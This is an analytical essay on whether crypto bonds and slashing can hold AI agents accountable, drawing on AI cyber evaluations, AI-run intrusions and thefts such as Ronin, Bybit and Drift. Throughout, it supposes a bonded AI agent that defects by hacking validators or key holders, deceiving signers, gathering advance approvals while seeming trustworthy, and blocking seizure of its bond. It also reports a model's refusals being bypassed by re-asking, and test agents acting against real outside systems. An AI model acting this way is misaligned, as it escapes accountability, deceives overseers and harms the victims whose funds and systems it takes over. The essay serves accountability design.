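GPT-6.2 Astra's median run takes less than the roughly 27 hours for which an Ethereum validator stays liable after exiting, while GPT-6 Astra's takes longer. But an agent that plans its defection in advance can break in before those hours begin.

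Zero Energy was easier than a well-defended company in some respects. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. It ran automated protection on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. It also switched off an important Windows protection for stored credentials because it didn't work properly in the simulator. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who cautions that the results don't prove AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. AISI nevertheless regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), because it thinks the models can probably do more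 than it observed.

The absence of defenders is the most important limitation for a bond. A security team that notices an intruder in the third hour of a 15-hour attack can isolate the machine and replace the key. A large staking company may have such a team on duty all night, but a three-person oracle project almost certainly doesn't.

Safeguards on commercial models might stop a bonded agent from trying any of this, but they do little to restrain open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again. A long run on a range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro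 got less far. AISI warns that the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

A long-term bond also has to withstand future attackers. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, when a one-year bond ends, the agent that posted it can buy help from models that handle tasks about six times as long as leading models could at the start. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that AISI's longest tasks could barely measure their abilities.

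### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Amazon's security staff could observe one AI-run campaign in unusual detail because its operator had left the agents' control panel open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) gives the fullest account. The operator, whom Amazon links to China, used Cairn, a free program that directs AI agents in testing or attacking computer systems. The operator gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine.

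The agents spent about 16 hours trying to take over a database server that required no password, and failed. They then spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, using about 80 real usernames gathered from staff lists and research papers, and failed again. Then they examined an obscure medical-imaging program and found a previously unknown flaw in how it handled the names of uploaded files. Within about 11 minutes of starting to map the program, they could write files anywhere on the server. In a later session, they used the same flaw to take full control.

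The 11 minutes are weak evidence of how long a typical break-in takes, because nobody knows how many other programs would have resisted for days. The failed attempts are at least as relevant to bonds. They used up some of the operator's computing time and apparently had no other consequence, so the agents could keep trying until an attack worked. An agent that defects only after its attack has worked can keep trying in the same way.

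Other companies have also found Cairn in use. The security company Palo Alto Networks counted 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and the agents compromised at least 10 of those organisations, according to UA.News' *Amazon says AI agents found a zero-day vulnerability in 11 minutes*. The count includes only operations that investigators discovered, so the true success rate may be much higher or lower than the observed rate of about half.

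Most reported intrusions needed no new flaw. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, describes agents that used known methods to map a company's systems, search its code and seize its most powerful credentials in under 10 hours. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports that a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* summarises the NCSC's assessment that the weaknesses were old and that AI made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. An operator who patches promptly and guards credentials well would therefore have avoided much of the damage so far.

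Some of the agents that went out of control in 2026 had no criminal operator. AI developers and AISI disclosed cases in which agents under test had acted against real outside systems.

### The disputed role of AI in the thefts of 2026

The largest cryptocurrency thefts of 2026 used methods that the contract tests didn't cover. Thieves got into Drift, a trading platform, through the people who held its keys, and into KelpDAO, a staking service, through network infrastructure that its contracts relied on. Xiao and colleagues had excluded stolen keys and the deception of staff from their benchmark because these were beyond their agents' abilities.

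This is a serious objection to reading the tests as a forecast. If contract flaws were as easy to exploit as the 51% figure suggests, one might expect the largest thefts to have exploited them. But thieves take whichever route is easiest for them, and skilled people have long experience of deceiving others. Flaws in code can also still cause large losses. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading application.

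It is hard to establish whether AI helped with the 2026 thefts, and the public forensic evidence that it did is thin. The transfers recorded on a blockchain look the same whether a person or a program planned them. A persuasive message to an employee also doesn't reliably show whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Stronger cases have depended on records from the attacker's side. Amazon could read the Cairn panel. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe a state-sponsored campaign against around 30 organisations in September 2025, which Anthropic detected on its own service and in which agents did 80% to 90% of the work. Without such records, investigators rely on the style of the code. ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days* reports that Google's researchers judged that AI had probably written one criminal exploit, largely because the code contained many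 tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. A careful attacker could easily delete both the comments and the score.

Missing evidence of such attacks is therefore weak evidence that they haven't happened. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think almost nothing is known about how attacking agents behave or what traces they leave. The thefts do show that key holders and infrastructure can be the easiest layers to attack. The same is true for an AI agent if it can deceive the key holders itself or pay someone else to do it.

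### Beating several defences at once

An attacker needs only one exploit to block an enforcement step that has no backup. If one working detector out of five is enough to trigger a penalty, the attacker has to disable all five and keep them disabled until the bond can no longer be seized.

Agents are already good at finding flaws. GPT-5 found new ones without being told what kind to look for, and the Ethereum Foundation now uses agents to search for bugs in client software. GPT-5.4's perfect record on price manipulation is weaker evidence than it appears, because its instructions specified the kind of flaw. Agents are less dependable at exploiting flaws, with success rates from 2 in 20 on the hardest contract cases to 12 in 12 on Zero Energy.

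None of these tests required an agent to hold several exploits and use them together. Zero Energy involved a long chain of steps, but the agent could use each one as soon as it worked and retry the ones that failed. The state-sponsored campaign hit about 30 organisations at once, but each break-in was useful by itself. If each attack independently succeeds 10 times in 19, as in the Cairn count, at least one of five succeeds 98% of the time, while all five succeed only 4% of the time. At a success rate of 95%, all five succeed 77% of the time, so redundancy gives much less protection.

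Unused exploits also lose their value when someone else finds the flaw first. During the experiment on fresh contracts, an anonymous volunteer rescued the money exposed by one of the two new flaws. A thief exploited the other flaw four days after the agent had found it. Using an exploit can reveal it too. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) that criminals benefit most from using a new flaw quickly and widely, because extortion alerts the victims.

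An agent that finds flaws quickly can overcome much of this. Suppose it needs five flaws, and each one it holds has a 10% chance per month of being fixed before use. If it finds one a month and can't replace any it loses, it has a 35% chance of holding all five when it finds the last. If it finds one a day, the chance is 97%. Defenders can run the same kind of agents, but even if that raised the monthly chance of a fix to 50%, an attacker finding one flaw a day would still have all five 79% of the time. Against an attacker this fast, the bond's protection depends on how hard each flaw is to find and whether breaking the five parts takes five different flaws.

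## Validators and key holders

Slashing and threshold schemes both assume that an attacker can't control enough validators or key holders at once. If a single break-in or lie can compromise many of them, having a large number gives much less protection than it seems to.

### When the offenders control the blocks

Validators have to finalize the block that carries a slashing penalty, so offenders who hold enough of the stake decide whether they are punished. *Too Late to Slash* contrasts this with an ordinary loan, where the bank seizes the collateral without needing the borrower's consent.

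In *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, Buterin and Griffith (2017) designed Ethereum's slashing rules for a hybrid system in which miners, who compete by spending computing power, produced the blocks, and validators with deposits only voted on them. Guilty validators could have stopped a penalty only with help from a majority of the mining power, which was a different resource held largely by other people. In September 2022 Ethereum dropped mining and gave block production to the validators, so the validators who enforce penalties now come from the same group as those accused.

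*Too Late to Slash* defines the monopoly threshold as the smallest share of stake that gives a coalition complete control, meaning it can always finalize two conflicting blocks and choose which transactions the chain includes. On Ethereum that would be about two thirds.

Two obvious remedies are weak against such a coalition. The first is to reward members who report the others. The coalition can counter this by requiring each member to post a deposit at least as large as any reward the member could collect. Members forfeit their deposits if anyone in the coalition is slashed. The second remedy is to punish validators just for signing up to an attack. But if they sign up anonymously, the evidence against any one of them is equally consistent with innocence, so a rule that never slashes honest validators can't use it.

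The paper acknowledges that its construction is idealized. The construction omits the fall in the currency's price that a successful attack might cause, which would matter much more to a coalition that owns two thirds of the stake than to an intruder who has taken over other people's validators.

### What a third, a half and two thirds of the stake allow

*Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the Ethereum project's website, describes what an attacker gains at each level. The table's last column adds the evidence each attack leaves.

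| Share of stake | What the attacker can do | Proof of an offence |
|---|---|---|
| One third, not voting | Stop blocks from becoming final | None |
| Just over one third, voting twice | Make two rival histories final, if it also controls when messages arrive | Two conflicting votes from each validator |
| More than one half | Choose which blocks the chain builds on and leave out transactions | None needed |
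| Two thirds | Finalize any valid history alone, and reverse blocks already final | Conflicting votes if it reverses a final block, which it can keep off its own chain |

The figure in the second row follows from the rule that a block needs votes from two thirds of the stake to become final. Suppose an attacker with 34% of the stake votes for two competing histories, and the honest 66% splits evenly between them. Each history then gets 67%. To split the honest vote this way, the attacker has to deliver each block to about half of the honest validators, which is difficult on a real network.

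Ethereum continues to produce blocks while finality is stalled, so validators with one third of the stake can delay certainty about a penalty without keeping the evidence off the chain. The protocol also drains the deposits of validators that fail to vote until the rest regain a two-thirds majority. In Tendermint-type blockchains, a block needs two thirds of the votes to be confirmed, so validators with one third can halt the chain. A halt also freezes the offender's withdrawal, but if an escrow contract sets a calendar deadline for reporting the defection, that deadline may pass before the chain restarts.

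If an agent's bond is held in an Ethereum contract, validators with a majority of the stake can protect it by refusing to build on any block that contains the report against the agent. The report then never enters the chain, and the agent keeps its deposit. This doesn't require two conflicting histories, and the validators commit no slashable offence.

*Too Late to Slash* puts the total staked on Ethereum at roughly $100 billion, so buying a majority of that stake would cost about $50 billion. Nobody would spend that much to save a $10 million bond. The threat is more realistic on a small blockchain with little stake, or where an attacker can take over validators without buying them.

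### What accountable safety promises

Buterin and Griffith proved that two conflicting checkpoints can't both become final unless validators with at least one third of the deposits have broken a slashing rule, a property called accountable safety. If two rival checkpoints at the same height each have votes from validators with two thirds of the deposits, the two groups must share at least one third of the deposits, and every validator in both groups has broken a slashing rule by voting for both checkpoints. The rule against surround votes covers checkpoints at different heights.

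The theorem guarantees that the evidence exists, but not that it reaches an honest validator in time, that a block includes it, or that the owner of a key used in a violation was the one using it.

It also doesn't cover stalling. A silent validator may be attacking or may have lost its internet connection, and other validators can't tell which. *Babylon* (2022) proves that, without additional trust assumptions, validators can't irrefutably identify a single culprit when a proof-of-stake blockchain stalls, even if messages arrive reliably.

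*Accountable Liveness* (2025) narrows that gap with protocols that can identify who caused a stall if the network misbehaves for less than half of each period and attackers hold less than half of the stake. *SoK* (2026), a survey of Tendermint designs, explains that a stall here means a transaction left unconfirmed past a deadline, and that each stall should yield a certificate naming a large share of those responsible. Once attackers hold half of the stake, no protocol that meets the usual safety standard on an unreliable network can do this, even when the network is working perfectly.

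An agent that blocks the forfeiture of its own bond by keeping a report off the chain is using the attack that leaves the least proof. That attack may expose no one to slashing, whereas forging a second history exposes at least a third of the stake.

Buterin and Griffith proposed a defence against chains that omit evidence of an offence. Let δ be the longest time a message can take to reach everybody. Under their rule, a validator that sees an offence at time t rejects any chain that has a block dated later than t + 2δ but still omits the evidence. If offenders must wait more than 4δ to withdraw their deposits, they lose those deposits on every chain that honest participants accept. The proof is informal, and the chain can stall if participants disagree about whether the evidence arrived on time.

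"Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget" proposed a withdrawal delay of about four months. An Ethereum validator that leaves through an empty queue today waits about 27 hours, which satisfies the paper's 4δ condition only if every message arrives within 6 hours and 45 minutes. Large coalitions wait much longer because exits are limited to 256 ETH per epoch, so each million ETH takes about 17 days to leave. The members can't all queue beforehand because a validator that has exited can no longer vote. The draft Gloas rules would let a third of all stake leave in about seven weeks.

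### Three theorems on punishing an attacker in time

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) worked out when a blockchain can punish an attacker without hurting anyone else. They call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse", or EAAC, if, with prices held fixed, honest participants can always recover everything they invested and, after any consistency violation, the attacker can't recover all of its own investment. A consistency violation means that honest participants have confirmed incompatible histories.

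The results depend on who is online and how reliably messages travel. Honest participants may come and go in the dynamically available setting, while in the quasi-permissionless setting every honest participant with stake is always active. A synchronous network has a known limit on message delays, whereas a partially synchronous one has an initial period of unknown length during which delays can be arbitrarily long.

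Their Theorem 4.1 shows that in the dynamically available setting, no protocol can both keep confirming transactions and be EAAC against an attacker who may control up to half of the resources. This holds even if the network is synchronous and the attacker's holdings never change. In the proof, one of two equal groups ignores the other and privately builds its own history. When that group publishes its history, a newcomer can't tell which group was honest, so any rule that punished the attackers would punish honest participants if the roles were reversed.

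Theorem 4.2 assumes that all honest stakeholders are active but the network is only partially synchronous. If a protocol must keep working against attackers with up to a share ρ<sub>l</sub> of the stake, it can't be expensive to attack in the absence of collapse (EAAC) against an attacker with up to 1 − 2ρ<sub>l</sub>. The theorem's only condition on stakes is that someone who withdraws on the chain eventually gets the money. In the standard case, where the protocol tolerates any attacker with less than one third of the stake, an attacker with one third can cause a consistency violation and escape all punishment.

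The attack works without breaking any cryptography. Two honest groups, X and Z, each hold a third of the stake and can't communicate with each other. The attackers, Y, hold the remaining third. Y behaves towards each honest group as if the other had gone silent, so each group continues alone, confirms its own transactions, and lets Y withdraw its money before X and Z compare histories.

Theorem 5.1 is the positive result. For every ρ below 1/3 and every ρ* below 2/3, there is a proof-of-stake protocol for the quasi-permissionless setting with two guarantees. It stays live and consistent under partial synchrony against an attacker with up to ρ of the stake. It is also EAAC against an attacker with up to ρ*, provided no message takes longer than a known limit, Δ*, which may be days or weeks. The attacker keeps at most the fraction

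$$\alpha = \max\left(0, \frac{\rho^* - 1/3}{\rho^*}\right)$$

of its investment. An attacker with half of the stake can therefore keep a third of what it put in and loses the rest. The two-thirds limit can rise only if the protocol gives up some resistance to stalling. A protocol that has to survive only 20% of validators going silent can punish attackers with anything below 80%.

Penalties therefore depend on timing. Budish and colleagues show that either confirming a transaction or cashing out a stake must take an amount of time that grows with the network's worst possible delay. In their protocol, stake stays locked until the end of the epoch after the one in which it last voted, and an epoch lasts longer than 2Δ*. If Δ* were one day, each epoch would have to exceed two days.

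Even a long lock on stake can fail if the attacker controls when the evidence appears. Budish and colleagues found this problem in standard Tendermint, which has two stages of voting. Attackers can hold back the last few votes for one of two conflicting blocks, wait until they have withdrawn their stake, and then publish the votes. A third stage of voting solves this because honest validators must then have received the incriminating votes before the epoch ended. Ethereum uses a different protocol, so the fix doesn't carry over directly, but anyone designing a bond should check whether an offender can delay the evidence.

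Any assumed value of Δ* is also hard to justify when a capable agent is involved. A designer can set a generous limit based on past outages, but if an agent can delay messages for longer than that, the condition Theorem 5.1 depends on no longer holds.

A more basic difficulty is that the attacker may not own the stake it controls. The theorems measure the attacker's loss by counting that stake, which is reasonable if the attacker bought it. But an agent that breaks into staking companies controls votes that belong to somebody else. Slashing then works as designed and identifies the right keys, but it destroys the victims' money, while the agent loses at most its own deposit. Removing the hijacked validators still limits further damage, but slashing does almost nothing to deter the intruder.

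Removing an attacker's validators can help the chain recover. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) describes a protocol in which one round of recovery prevents further violations by an attacker who started with less than 5/9 of the validators. If an attacker with 5/9 loses a third of the original total, it keeps 2/9 out of the 6/9 that remain, which is one third. An attacker who started with less than 5/9 would be left with less than a third, too few to attack again. With two rounds, the limit on the starting share rises to two thirds. Beyond that, people have to abandon the captured chain and agree on another.

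### How many key holders an attacker needs

Far fewer people usually control an escrow than control a blockchain. Under the rule given earlier, forging a seizure takes k compromised holders and blocking one takes n − k + 1. The table applies this rule to four schemes. Its probabilities assume that an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each holder.

| Scheme | Needed to forge | Chance | Needed to block | Chance |
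|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 0.09% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27% |
| 8-of-9 | 8 | Below 0.001% | 2 | 23% |

Requiring all three holders to sign, instead of any two of the three, makes theft about 28 times less likely but a blocked seizure nearly ten times more likely. The same key holders can often release a bond as well as seize it. A defecting agent can then either block the seizure, which takes n − k + 1 holders, or forge its own release, which takes k. It will choose the option that takes fewer holders, and that number is largest when k is a bare majority, as in 2-of-3 and 5-of-9.

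Blocking is also easier per holder than forging, which requires a valid signature from each one. An attacker can block a signature by deleting the holder's key, keeping the holder offline until the deadline or persuading them that the seizure is unjust.

### Ronin, Bybit and Drift

Three large thefts show how attackers have obtained the k signatures. In each, the thieves forged a payment rather than blocking one, and took money from companies and their customers. None of the thefts involved an AI agent trying to escape a bond.

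Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for the game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held money that users had moved from Ethereum, and any payout needed signatures from five of nine key holders, called validators. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. According to ForkLog, a phishing attack on one Sky Mavis employee gave the thief access to the company's systems and those four keys. The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organization that had let Sky Mavis use its validator during an earlier collaboration. ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency* reports that most of Sky Mavis's access to that validator ended a month later, but some remained, and the thief used it.

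In March 2022 the thief took 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar, in two transactions. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, nobody noticed until six days later, when a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ETH. Ronin's *Back to Building* says the team had no proper system for tracking large outflows.

Key custody failed at Ronin. A thief nominally needed keys from five holders, but two organizations held all five, and one still had access to the other's signature. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis said afterwards it would require eight of nine signatures. The higher threshold makes theft harder, but if the bridge had been holding bonds under that rule, two missing keys would have been enough to block a seizure.

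In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ETH, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without needing to steal the signers' keys. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that at least three people had to approve a transfer through Safe{Wallet}, a widely used service for shared control of funds. The thieves altered what those people saw, so the signers used their real keys to approve the theft, believing it was a routine transaction.

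The false display came from Safe's web page, and Bybit's own infrastructure was intact. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that someone had added malicious code to the page two days earlier. The code ran only when the transaction came from particular contracts, including Bybit's, so other users would have had little reason to suspect anything. The attackers gained access through a Safe developer's machine, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*.

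Drift, which runs on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026 through approvals that its signers had given in advance. A Solana transaction normally expires soon after somebody signs it, but a feature called a durable nonce removes that time limit, so a signature can stay valid until someone uses it. QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) says the attacker deceived two of five signers into approving malicious transactions with durable nonces, then used the signatures to seize administrative control and empty the platform in under 12 minutes.

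According to Four Pillars' timeline, the attacker began setting up the durable nonces on 23 March. On 27 March Drift moved to new signing arrangements for unrelated reasons, which should have spoiled the plan, but within five days the attacker had regained access to signers under the new arrangements. The attacker then listed a worthless token as collateral, switched off withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against the token. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, attributes the deception to North Korean actors.

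The failure at Drift lay in the gap between signers approving a transaction and its execution. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) points out that expiry normally acts as a safety layer, because a signer who has second thoughts can wait for the approval to lapse. This suggests that an agent could collect approvals for the release of its own bond while it is still behaving well and nobody is suspicious, then use them on the day it defects. Approvals that expire within minutes, and a delay before any release takes effect, would make this much harder.

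### Stolen keys and deceived signers

Requiring more key holders to sign protects well against stolen keys, provided a thief has to steal each key separately. It helps less when the holders still have their keys but are wrong about what they are signing, because one false page can deceive everyone who relies on it, however many there are. Check Point Research concluded from the Bybit theft that requiring several signatures does not guarantee security if an attacker can manipulate what the signers see.

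Extra signers help if some of them check independently. Suppose each signer has a 20% chance of verifying a transaction on a separate device with different software, and that anyone who does so refuses to sign a false one. Three required signers would all approve a false transaction 51% of the time, and ten would do so only 11% of the time. But requiring ten signers seriously weakens a bond, because an attacker can block a seizure by stopping just one more key holder than the number of spares. Improving the checks works better than adding signers. If three signers each verify 90% of the time, a false transaction succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

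Deception can block a seizure too. Code like that in the Bybit theft, which changed a transaction as people signed it, could presumably replace a legitimate seizure with something harmless and show the signers a false confirmation that it had worked. Theft victims eventually notice that their money is gone, but a failed seizure leaves the balance unchanged, so the signers might not discover the failure until the agent had withdrawn its bond.

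### What separate operators share

In each theft, the signers were less independent than their number implied. One company controlled four of Ronin's nine keys and had leftover access to a fifth. Bybit's signers all depended on one web page, which the thieves could change through one developer's machine. The founder of the security company SlowMist told CryptoSlate that anyone using Safe's shared-signature service could in theory have been a victim. Other users escaped because the thieves limited the attack to chosen targets, not because the users were separated from one another.

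Suppose all nine holders in a 5-of-9 scheme use the same tool, and an attacker who compromises it controls all nine. If the tool has a 1% chance of being compromised and each holder has a separate 10% chance, sharing the tool raises the chance of a forged seizure from 0.09% to about 1.1%. Adding holders who use the same tool cannot bring that chance below 1%.

This overlap can't be measured from a blockchain's records alone. As Budish and colleagues explain, one participant can use any number of identities, which is why proof-of-stake protocols count stake instead of people. The records show which keys voted and how much each has at stake, but not whether a thousand validators rent machines from one hosting company, whether the same contractor can log in to all of them, or whether a single signing service holds their keys. Three thefts are also too few to establish how common such overlaps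 are, and investigators look hardest at the cases where something went wrong.

A designer choosing key holders for a bond can ask them who can log in to the signing machine, who can update the software that displays a transaction, and whether any former partner still has access. Ronin's fifth signature would have been safe if somebody had asked the last question in the months before the theft. Validators are harder to question, and even the most careful operator has to run a client that somebody else wrote. A bug in a popular client affects every validator that uses it.

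## Client software

Every Ethereum validator runs an execution client, which runs the contracts and works out who owns what, and a consensus client, which handles votes and finality. Several independent teams write each kind, so that a bug in one program doesn't determine what the whole network accepts. Feist (2022), in *Run the majority client at your own peril*, knew of no other blockchain that had seriously tried this, and attributed that to the large amount of extra work needed to maintain several clients. How well having several clients protects a bond depends on how much of the stake runs the faulty one.

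### What one bug does at each share of stake

Some bugs crash the client. Others, called consensus bugs, make it accept an invalid block, such as one that creates ETH from nothing. The table combines Feist's analysis with the one in eth2book's *Diversity*.

| Faulty client's share of stake | If it crashes | If it accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | Lost votes and empty slots, but blocks still become final | The correct chain wins and the network discards a block or two |
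| One third to one half | Nothing becomes final until enough validators return | The correct chain still wins |
| One half to two thirds | Nothing becomes final and most slots are empty | The chain splits, and at first neither side becomes final |
| Above two thirds | The same, with even fewer blocks | The invalid chain can become final in about 13 minutes |

If a client with less than a one-third share crashes, forfeiture is hardly affected, because the next block from a working client can include the evidence or the oracle's report. Above one third, a crash delays finality just as a deliberate refusal to vote would. When finality stalls for a long time, validators earn nothing for voting. eth2book explains that this rule raises the cost for an attacker who knocks rivals offline. The rule would do little to discourage an agent that wants to delay a penalty and doesn't care about voting rewards.

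After a split, the escrow contract exists on both chains, so an agent's bond could be forfeited on one and returned on the other. If an exchange follows the wrong chain, the agent can sell the returned funds there before anyone notices. Feist still prefers a split to having a single client, because anyone who runs two different clients can see the split at once, whereas a flawed chain would continue without that warning if there were only one client.

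A client bug could also make honest validators sign conflicting votes, which would amount to forged slashing on a huge scale. If this happened to a client with 10% of the stake, its validators would each lose about 30% of their stake under today's correlation penalty. Feist thought this extremely unlikely because the program that signs votes is small and well audited, and nearly all the slashings he knew of came from operators running the same validator in two places. He scored each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, and gave mass slashing 5, a mass crash 8 and an invalid block 15.

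### How honest operators get trapped

In the worst case, a client bug leads validators with more than two thirds of the stake to finalize an invalid block, and fixing the bug doesn't let them switch safely to the correct chain. Suppose all validators agree up to checkpoint 100, and the next block is invalid. The faulty client's validators vote from 100 to 101, then from 101 to 102, which makes 101 final on their chain. Their operators then install the fix and try to join the correct chain, where the last approved checkpoint is still 100. Any useful vote there has to run from 100 to 103 or later. Because that span encloses their earlier vote from 101 to 102, it is a surround vote, which is a slashable offence.

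They can't vote safely until the correct chain has approved a later checkpoint without them, which takes two thirds of the stake. Until then the protocol treats them as absent and drains their deposits. If the faulty client starts with a share s of the stake and the other validators lose nothing, its users must shrink to a third of what remains. The fraction of their stake they lose is

$$1 - \frac{1-s}{2s}$$

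Operators of a client with 70% of the stake would lose 79% of their stake, the figure Feist gives. At 80%, they would lose 87.5%. Just above two thirds, the loss is still 75%, whereas just below it Feist expects operators to lose less than 1%, assuming developers fix the bug within a day. However, eth2book points out that a client slightly below two thirds soon crosses that threshold on its own chain, as the validators absent from that chain lose stake there.

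All of this can happen without anyone breaking a slashing rule. Ethereum does not slash validators for voting for an invalid block, partly because the offence has no short proof. Checking whether a block is valid requires hundreds of megabytes or more of other data. Operators who chose a popular client in good faith would therefore lose most of their money through a penalty meant for validators that go offline.

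### Would a community let the penalties stand?

Feist wrote to persuade operators to switch clients, and he assumed that the losses would not be reversed. The size of the losses makes that doubtful. With about $100 billion staked, a bug in a client with a 70% share would destroy roughly $55 billion. Much of this would belong to staking companies' customers, who had no say in the choice of client.

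*What Happens If We Finalize an Invalid Block?* describes three responses to such an emergency and estimates how long each would take. The community can roll the chain back to the last valid block (days), accept the error and fix the bug for the future (hours), or wait for the drain on deposits to restore the correct chain (weeks to months). According to the guide, the choice would probably depend on how bad the error is. A small mistake in fee accounting could be left in place, but a bug that created unlimited new ETH would force a rollback, however disruptive.

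Waiting is the only course that applies the penalties as designed. If the community accepts the error, operators of the faulty client keep their money, and operators of correct software are penalized. eth2book calls that very unfair. After a rollback, new software could punish the majority, as the guide suggests, but the developers could just as easily spare them.

Feist's argument would be undermined if operators expected the community to rescue a large enough group. The majority client would then be the safe choice and a small client the risky one, because nobody would rescue its users. The threat of a penalty alone does not seem to have moved operators quickly. Prysm, a consensus client, appeared to run 68.1% of validators in January 2022, and two years later the execution client Geth also had more than two thirds. Just after a bug in a smaller client had drawn attention to the danger,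 the developer Lefteris Karapetsas argued on Unchained's *The black swan event that could cause a fork in Ethereum again* that the incentive system was poorly designed. Public pressure may have influenced operators as much as the penalty did. Coinbase, one of the largest validators on Geth, announced that it would move to several clients, according to Cointelegraph's *Geth Ethereum network share falls* (2024).

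In February 2025, three of the five execution clients on Holesky, a test network, had the wrong address for the contract that takes validators' deposits, so they accepted an invalid block. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* recounts that developers found the cause within an hour and soon released a patch. By then, a supermajority had voted for the bad chain, and one of its checkpoints had received the first of the two approvals needed to make it final. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that even the team behind Lodestar, a minority consensus client, had paired all its validators with Geth.

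*All Core Devs* (2025), the notes of the developers' regular call on 27 February, records a plan for operators to switch off slashing protection, the local record that keeps a validator from signing conflicting votes. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) had advised operators to keep that protection on, but changed its advice on 28 February. Holesky's currency is worthless, so operators could sacrifice their stake to get the network working, which owners of real money would find hard to accept. Finality still took weeks to return.

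Forgiving the conflicting votes on the main network would be technically awkward as well as contentious. The votes would carry valid signatures, and anyone could submit them as evidence later, so every client would need a permanent list of offences to ignore. A blanket amnesty for a certain period would be simpler, but it would make a large amount of stake immune from slashing for weeks, and its owners could sell the use of it to an attacker. An amnesty would also protect an agent that triggered the bug itself and hid its own deliberate double votes among thousands of accidental ones.

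I expect a community would forgive at least part of a loss this large if it found a workable method. That doesn't mean it would forgive one agent's ordinary default. But a rollback made for other people's benefit could also undo the seizure of that agent's bond, and somebody would then have to resubmit the evidence before the deadline.

### Prysm's outage and the stalls of 2023

No invalid block has become final on Ethereum's main network, but client bugs have taken large numbers of validators offline. On 4 December 2025, hours after the Fusaka upgrade, nearly every Prysm node ran out of computing resources. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* traces the failure to votes from nodes that were probably out of sync with the network. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt an old state of the chain, and some nodes attempted more than 700 of these rebuilds at once. The faulty code had run on test networks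 for a month without causing trouble.

Over 42 epochs (about four and a half hours), 248 of 1,344 slots had no block. Voting participation fell as low as 75%, and validators missed about 382 ETH in rewards. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) used independent data and found that the share of missed slots peaked above 30%. Blocks continued to become final because less than a third of the stake was offline. With 18.5% of slots empty, evidence of an offence would have waited an average of about 15 seconds for a block instead of 12, too small a difference to help a defector. A defector would have gained more if the only detector or oracle watching it ran on Prysm.

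Two failures in May 2023 had a similar cause and did stop finality. Votes for old blocks overloaded both Prysm and Teku, another consensus client, and participation fell to 40% on 11 May and 30.7% the next day.

| | 11 May 2023 | 12 May 2023 | 4 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest participation | 40% | 30.7% | 75% |
| Blocks missed | About 47 | About 149 | 248 |
| Delay to finality | 4 epochs | 9 epochs | None |

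The chain recovered both times without intervention. Prysm's team estimated that the two days cost 28 ETH in penalties and at least 55 ETH in lost revenue. Lighthouse, the other large consensus client, stayed up because it dropped the troublesome votes. Prysm's developers concede that this was the better choice that day, though they think it would have caused problems if the network had actually split.

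These were accidents, but according to the 2023 post-mortem, an attacker could use such votes to overload nodes. Prysm changed how it checked old votes after those failures, but new code reintroduced a similar weakness two and a half years later. A bonded agent could look for similar regressions by comparing each release with the list of past failures.

### Current client shares

No one can be certain which client a validator runs. *Data Methodology*, on clientdiversity.org, explains that crawlers count nodes by the name each one reports, so a node with a thousand validators counts the same as a node with one. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) counts slots instead, using requests that proposers sent to a service run by the research company Flashbots. This method gives more weight to large operators but misses those who don't use the service. The table compares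 these counts with the node counts in Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*.

| Client | Share of nodes, June 2026 | Share of slots or blocks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consensus** | | |
| Lighthouse | 54.7% | 39% |
| Prysm | 21.3% | 15% |
| Teku | 9.3% | 8% |
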